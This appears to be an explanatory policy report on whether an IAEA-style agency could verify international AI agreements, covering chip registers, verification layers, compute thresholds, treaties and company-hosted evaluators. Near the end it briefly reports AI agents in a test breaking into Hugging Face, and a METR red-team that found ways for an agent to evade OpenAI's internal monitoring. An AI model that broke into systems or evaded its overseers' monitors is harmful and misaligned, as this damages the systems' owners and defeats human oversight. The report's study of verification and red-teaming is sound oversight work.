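For comparison, Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 165,000 seals and other items a year. His worst case is 3.5 times that number, but the 2026 figures are a small fraction of it. If the stock has doubled since late 2025, the 460 checks would become 920.

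The sample can be small because a frontier training run uses so many chips. A hundred thousand chips are 0.5% of the world's stock, so a modest random sample will very probably include at least one of them. By contrast, nuclear inspectors looking for two missing fuel assemblies would have to check most of the assemblies in a pond.

One round of checks a year may be too slow, however, because a training run can be over in months. If a treaty required inspectors to detect the misuse of 5,000 chips within three months, they would need about 9,200 checks every quarter, or some 37,000 a year. This is still well below the nuclear workload, but the formula holds only if a check always reveals that a chip is missing or altered. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is present, but confirming that nobody has altered it is harder, and they do not yet have an agreed method.

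Travel would probably cost more than the checks, because inspectors would have to be able to reach every site. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which hold leading-edge AI chips. The IAEA already makes nearly 3,000 field visits a year.

Baker also estimates the cost of interrupting work. He assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day and, to be very cautious, that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy. On these assumptions, the loss is 0.006% of world output, compared with about 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker warns that all these figures are extremely rough. They also leave out the cost of designing and making chips with the required features. Even so, the number of inspections does not look like a serious obstacle to a register of chips.

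### Which IAEA tools could be in use soon

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware. Krawec also assesses how technically complex each tool would be, whether it would require several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

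One of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail is a database of open-source information, which Krawec rates highly. The IAEA's version searches news, journals, company announcements and social media twice a day, labels each item by country and facility, and passes it to analysts, who confirm or discard it. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's public data on chip sales and data centres already cover part of this.

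Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could similarly publish incident reports, news of outside audits and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. They already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, but each company decides what to include.

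Krawec gives the low rating to hardware inventories, in which a data centre's operator would confidentially list its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Nuclear accountancy depends on similar lists, and Baker's register could not work without them. The rating is low because no international body has the power to demand such a list, not because the list would be hard to compile. The ratings thus mainly reflect how easily someone could start using a tool, rather than how much it would prove. A public database is most useful for contradicting a declaration, which AI developers currently have no duty to make.

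### What the chips compute

A complete register would show where AI chips are but not how they are used, and the same chips can train a prohibited model one month and serve an ordinary chatbot the next. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because when they confirm that plutonium is still in its sealed container, they also confirm that it is not in a bomb.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It divides the task of verification much as nuclear inspectors do. AI inspectors would have to confirm that declared work took place as described and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. They would also have to confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.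 Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it would verify | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which work a chip did, from records the chip itself keeps | Some features are already common; their use for verification poses unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | Could suit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
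| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Could suit existing chips; needs sensors, methods of analysis and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any part of a declaration that staff know about | Close to ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
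| National intelligence | Any part of a declaration, including whether it is complete | Already exists; other states find the results hard to check |

Inspectors can check declared training by repeating some of it. The developer keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of the run. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random, rerun them on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. By the same sampling rule as before, if 1% of the stretches are false, about 230 reruns give a 90% chance of finding one, provided that a rerun always exposes a false stretch. A practical difficulty is that identical computations on AI chips can give slightly different results. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this when a finished model is running.

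Repeating the declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else. For this, inspectors need a balance like the one for nuclear material:

unexplained computing = total computing, estimated from sensors − computing in declared work

Large sites then pose the same difficulty as large reprocessing plants. Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If inspectors could estimate a site's total computing with a standard deviation of 1%, as in the reprocessing example, and kept the same limits on false alarms and missed violations, the smallest amount they could reliably detect at Prometheus would be the work of about 25,000 H100s. That is well above the "thousands" of chips whose use Baker and colleagues want to verify. The true error could be larger or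 smaller than 1%, and Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's efficiency and power use among the unsolved research problems. They expect security features in the chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

The inspectors must also do all this without learning the developer's secrets. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent on a smaller scale. When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, a soft cover hid the warheads' design but left their number visible. The equivalent for AI is a device that analyses confidential data and reports only whether they match the declaration. The inspectors would need to trust its answer, and the developer would need to know that it reveals nothing else.

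Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but they describe many of the technologies as not yet built or thoroughly tested. Until research advances, they expect the three technical layers to be too weak for states to rely on. The three layers that involve people could start sooner and provide some assurance. They call for funding, pilot projects and attempts by outside experts to defeat the proposed systems.

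Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from the same premise in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states may agree only to rules they can verify. They also conclude that workable approaches exist and that research now would reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. They see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. The checks described here apply to large groups of chips in data centres, so they would not cover a drone that carries its own small processor.

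### Data centres that nobody declared

Inspectors can find particles from uranium enrichment years later, but training a model on AI chips leaves no such residue. To find a hidden data centre, they would have to rely on other signs, mainly its electricity use, its heat and the purchases needed to build it.

High electricity use is a strong sign of a data centre large enough for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that one AI chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts, along with power lines and cooling equipment to match. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 20 megawatts, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial use.

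Satellites can already photograph large buildings and their cooling equipment. Krawec suggests further research on whether heat and radar images can show how a data centre is operating. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the images are less robust. All these signs fade once a site shuts down, whereas uranium particles persist. The nearest substitute for those particles would be a tamper-evident log inside each chip. Inspectors could read what a chip had done months earlier, but only if they found the chip and its maker had built in the log.

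### Copies of model weights

Nuclear accountancy works because material that leaves one place is missing there. But anyone with access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show no loss. Some developers publish their weights for everyone to download.

Baker and colleagues respond by proposing to verify large-scale chip use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, and so does serving it to a mass public, however many copies of the weights exist. Inspectors could therefore check that a model had passed the required tests before its developer released it widely. This does little about a copy that runs on a few machines for a few people. If a model is dangerous even in the hands of a small group, checks on large data centres have to work before and during training.

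Chips with the right security features might one day help confirm where a model is stored. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on how to verify the location of models and data, even when someone has tried to disguise them.

Inspections could put model weights at risk. The IAEA has a good record with confidential information. According to an agency report quoted by Baker, it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But leaked weights would give a competitor the finished product, whereas a leaked plant layout gives it only part of what it needs. AI developers would therefore have good reason to demand stronger protection than nuclear plant owners did.

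### No significant quantity of computing

Inspectors also need to know how much material or computing is enough to matter. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is open to dispute, but it is based on a physical fact about bombs that does not change from year to year. States have not agreed on a comparable amount of computing above which an AI model becomes dangerous.

The usual substitute, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adopts, is a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Ideally, an international body might approve a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but AI safety is not yet understood well enough to make that a practical goal for verification.

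A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, reaching roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, a 2025 model. A threshold set at the frontier one year would therefore cover many ordinary models a few years later. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. Baker notes that the threshold would have to be updated to keep high-risk development covered.

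Lowering the threshold also makes inspection harder. Suppose algorithms halve the number of chips needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 100,000 chips would take 12,500, and inspectors would need about 3,700 checks instead of 460. If the world's stock of chips also doubled every year, they would need nearly 30,000. They could still manage that many, but the number would keep growing about fourfold a year.

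Another option is to test what a model can do. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. Baker and colleagues suggest testing how far a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and requiring developers to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. Such rules are closer to the danger than a count of operations. They still need a threshold to decide which models to test, and someone has to establish that passing the test means a model is safe. Baker and colleagues treat establishing this as a separate problem that verification cannot solve.

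States could start with a provisional threshold, as the IAEA did with its significant quantities. The IAEA has kept its figures for decades, but states would need a way to revise an AI threshold quickly.

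## Whether an agency like the IAEA could oversee AI

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want different things from it. The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an essay by three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for projects that aim at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer releases a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. Companies would first adopt parts of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

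The IAEA cannot decide whether a reactor may run. National regulators do that, and the agency's safety standards are mostly advisory. OpenAI's founders wanted an AI agency with power over deployment, so they were asking for a single body that would both inspect and license.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as VOA reported. In November 2026, a month before leaving office, he called at a summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop it within a year. This proposal is less definite than the one he favored in 2023, and it does not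 specify who would oversee the models or whether a state could refuse oversight.

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), a Time essay by Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, looks to a wider range of precedents, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and stockpiles. Robinson had already repeated a 2023 call by The Elders, a group of former leaders, for an international AI safety body in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

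These proposals draw on four functions of the IAEA:

| Function | What the IAEA does | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Publishes safety standards that states may adopt | Common tests and safety requirements for advanced models |
| Inspection | Verifies declared material and looks for undeclared activity | Checks on chips, large training runs and models |
| Sharing of benefits | Helps states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy | Shared computing power and help with testing models locally |
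| Emergency response | Passes on warnings of accidents and arranges assistance | Alerts about serious incidents and near misses |

Most of the dispute is about inspection, the only one of the agency's functions that requires a state to open its sites to outsiders. The agency could start its other functions without inspections, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties help with civilian nuclear technology to inspections.

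### The argument for an inspectorate

The case for an inspecting agency has three premises:

1. The risk crosses borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating only its own developers.
2. States will not hold back their own AI development without proof that their rivals are doing the same.
3. A neutral inspector can supply that proof.

At the Barbados summit, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said it should, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models. A small state that buys its AI abroad has few other ways to protect itself.

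A simple model shows how proof could change a government's decision. Suppose that, compared with racing ahead, a government gains R by holding back if its rival also does, and loses L by holding back if the rival cheats. If q is the probability that the rival complies, holding back is worthwhile when:

q × R > (1 − q) × L, and therefore q > L / (L + R)

If L is three times R, the government must be more than 75% sure that its rival is complying. If it starts out 50% sure, and inspectors who would catch 90% of cheats report nothing wrong, its confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, which is enough. If the inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the same report raises its confidence to only 67%, and the government keeps racing.

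Weak inspections may thus change nothing, and several of the technical methods for checking AI development are still unfinished. The model also assumes that a government prefers mutual restraint to winning. A government that would rather win has no reason to hold back, even if inspectors report that its rival is doing so. The premises also do not show that the inspector must be neutral, since rivals could inspect each other.

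### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of objects, whereas one AI model may write software, tutor a child and help plan a cyberattack. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) concludes that the technologies differ too much for nuclear governance to work well as a model for AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the comparison is harmful because it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. It was partly a response to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had presented the IAEA as an example to follow.

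Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, has similar doubts. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that the field is so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could lump all this together and pretend to manage it. He would prefer some common criteria and "certain minimum guarantees", worked out with the leading companies, much as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

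Supporters can reply by narrowing the agency's task. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The IAEA deals with this by tracking nuclear material rather than trying to manage everything states do with nuclear physics. An AI agency could likewise monitor only the largest training runs and leave medical or financial uses to the regulators of those sectors.

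The same reply answers part of the objection from Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because verifying a comprehensive ban is technically almost impossible. Limits on training runs that need 100,000 chips would be much easier to verify. Grossi's doubts also weigh heavily against an agency for AI in general but less against a narrow one, though states have not agreed on the threshold that would make it narrow.

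Another objection is that private companies, not governments, lead the field. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but rejects the model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, lists Stewart among the critics who stress the role of non-state developers and the difficulty of detecting digital technology.

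Private companies can be subject to international inspection. The IAEA's agreements bind states, which must then make plant owners, many of them private, admit inspectors. American chemical companies already receive OPCW inspectors, by consent or under a warrant. The harder problem is that a government may not want to impose inspections on companies it regards as a national advantage. Guterres describes power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and a state that has lost power over its companies would also find it harder to make them accept inspections.

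### Agreement, speed and enforcement

The bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to every government, but no comparable event has done this for AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that experts still disagree about whether, when and how the gravest threats would arise. According to an article summarised in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, nobody has established how AI could destroy the world.

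At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised worries about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

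The count of 135 overstates the agreement, because leaders who mention AI may be thinking of different dangers. Guterres spoke to the Security Council in November about autonomous weapons and AI-driven falsehoods as well as the need to verify the risks of frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A working nuclear inspection system was also slow to follow the bombing of Hiroshima. The IAEA opened 12 years later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that.

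This history also supports the complaint that institutions are too slow. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA's members took six years to agree on the model for the Additional Protocol. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year, which would amount to a more than 15,000-fold increase over six years.

States can reach agreement faster when the obligations are limited. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents with cross-border effects was in force by that October. A duty to report AI incidents might be established as quickly, but inspection rights would probably take longer because governments must first agree on what inspectors may see.

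Even a fast and competent inspectorate depends on others to punish violations. The Security Council may do little with the IAEA's findings, as the cases of North Korea and Iran showed. Wasil describes the same limit at the OPCW. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Syria's ally Russia could block stronger measures in the Council. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

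Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having because they give governments information they can trust. An AI agreement might need to last only until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely, although nobody knows how long that would take. States can also impose some penalties without the Council. French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed requiring companies to accept a set of safety principles before they can sell in a market. In a large enough market, this could put pressure on American companies even if their own government opposed international rules.

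### Whom the rules would bind

IAEA safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same division would send its inspectors mainly to countries with few advanced chips. It would inspect little in the United States and China, where, according to Guterres, the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated.

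Such a division could make sense if the aim were to stop dangerous AI from spreading beyond today's leaders. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict the supply of chips to states that stayed out. She also cites a warning by Emery-Xu and colleagues that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint that states without nuclear weapons have long made about the nuclear regime. If the main danger comes from the most capable models, a system that exempts the countries building them would leave most of that danger unaddressed.

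In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN. The plan would have bound both the United States and the Soviet Union by giving an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Hatz, attribute the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

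China might object to a cap on computing power for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a cap at current levels would keep China in second place. A cap that let China catch up would be hard for an American president to defend.

The American government currently rejects the idea outright. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). President Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at a summit in Shenzhen that November, where President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's appeal is weak evidence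 of what China would accept, because calling for cooperation commits Beijing to little as long as Washington refuses.

Rival states can create an oversight agency. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states founded the IAEA during a tense phase of the Cold War. But the agency would mostly inspect countries other than the superpowers, which the superpowers found easier to accept than inspections at home.

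Hatz defends using nuclear history in this way. Many of the authors she reviews draw on it for concepts, for warnings about failed policies, or to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. She argues that even learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good defence of studying the IAEA, but it does not answer the critics' main point, because it gives no reason to copy the institution.

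### Treaties with mutual inspection

Because any rules would have to bind the leaders in AI, some researchers look instead to US arms treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia. Wasil has argued for an AI version of "trust but verify", President Reagan's motto in his negotiations with the Soviet Union. The treaty Reagan signed in 1987 banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and together they had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year.

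Such treaties avoid several weaknesses of safeguards. Both leading powers accept the same limits, and each sends its own officials to check the other, so neither has to trust a neutral body. Enforcement doesn't depend on the Security Council, because if one side cheats, the other can leave the treaty and resume building, which is a serious threat between countries of similar strength.

The treaties were also fragile. The United States left the 1987 agreement in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. These agreements also mostly counted finished weapons and their delivery systems. An AI treaty would have to restrain development itself, and inspectors employed by a rival state would be working close to valuable trade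 secrets. According to Hatz, a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

A treaty between two countries also leaves out everyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to include them without exempting the most powerful countries, since it imposes the same ban on all its members, including the United States, China and Russia. Any member can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of another at as little as 12 hours' notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

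Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, combined the two approaches. In 1991 they set up a joint agency under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, while the IAEA draws its own conclusions about both. For AI, the United States and China could similarly inspect each other, with an international body to report the results and cover other states. This fits the distribution of AI power better than safeguards alone would. But unlike the United States and China, Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry.

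### What existed in late 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence. Stan notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. The channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than like safeguards, because it could help in a crisis but gives neither side a way to check what the other reports.

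The Paris Call, a declaration France launched on 9 November, has more participants but is not binding. Its first signatories were six countries and ten companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. The American government has preferred Trump's September agreement with company executives, which relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

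AI companies themselves arranged the closest thing to resident inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | IAEA inspectors | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
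|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sites and records named in the state's agreement; more under an Additional Protocol | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Inspectors report to the agency, which keeps most details confidential | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
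| Legal force | The state has a treaty obligation, and the Board can report a breach to the Security Council | The company's consent | The company's consent |

The evaluators have some advantages over an IAEA inspector. They can study how a model behaves and how its developer supervises it, and they can tell the public what they find. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's methods for monitoring its own AI agents and found several ways an agent could evade them.

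IAEA inspectors have a great advantage over AI evaluators because a treaty gives them the right of entry. A state may reject an individual inspector, but it breaks its agreement if it shuts out the agency altogether. An AI company can decide whether to host evaluators and on what terms. Evaluators at one company also cannot tell whether a competitor, or another country, is secretly training a more dangerous model. A Chinese official might learn a good deal about Anthropic from METR's reports, but would still have no right to send anyone to check.
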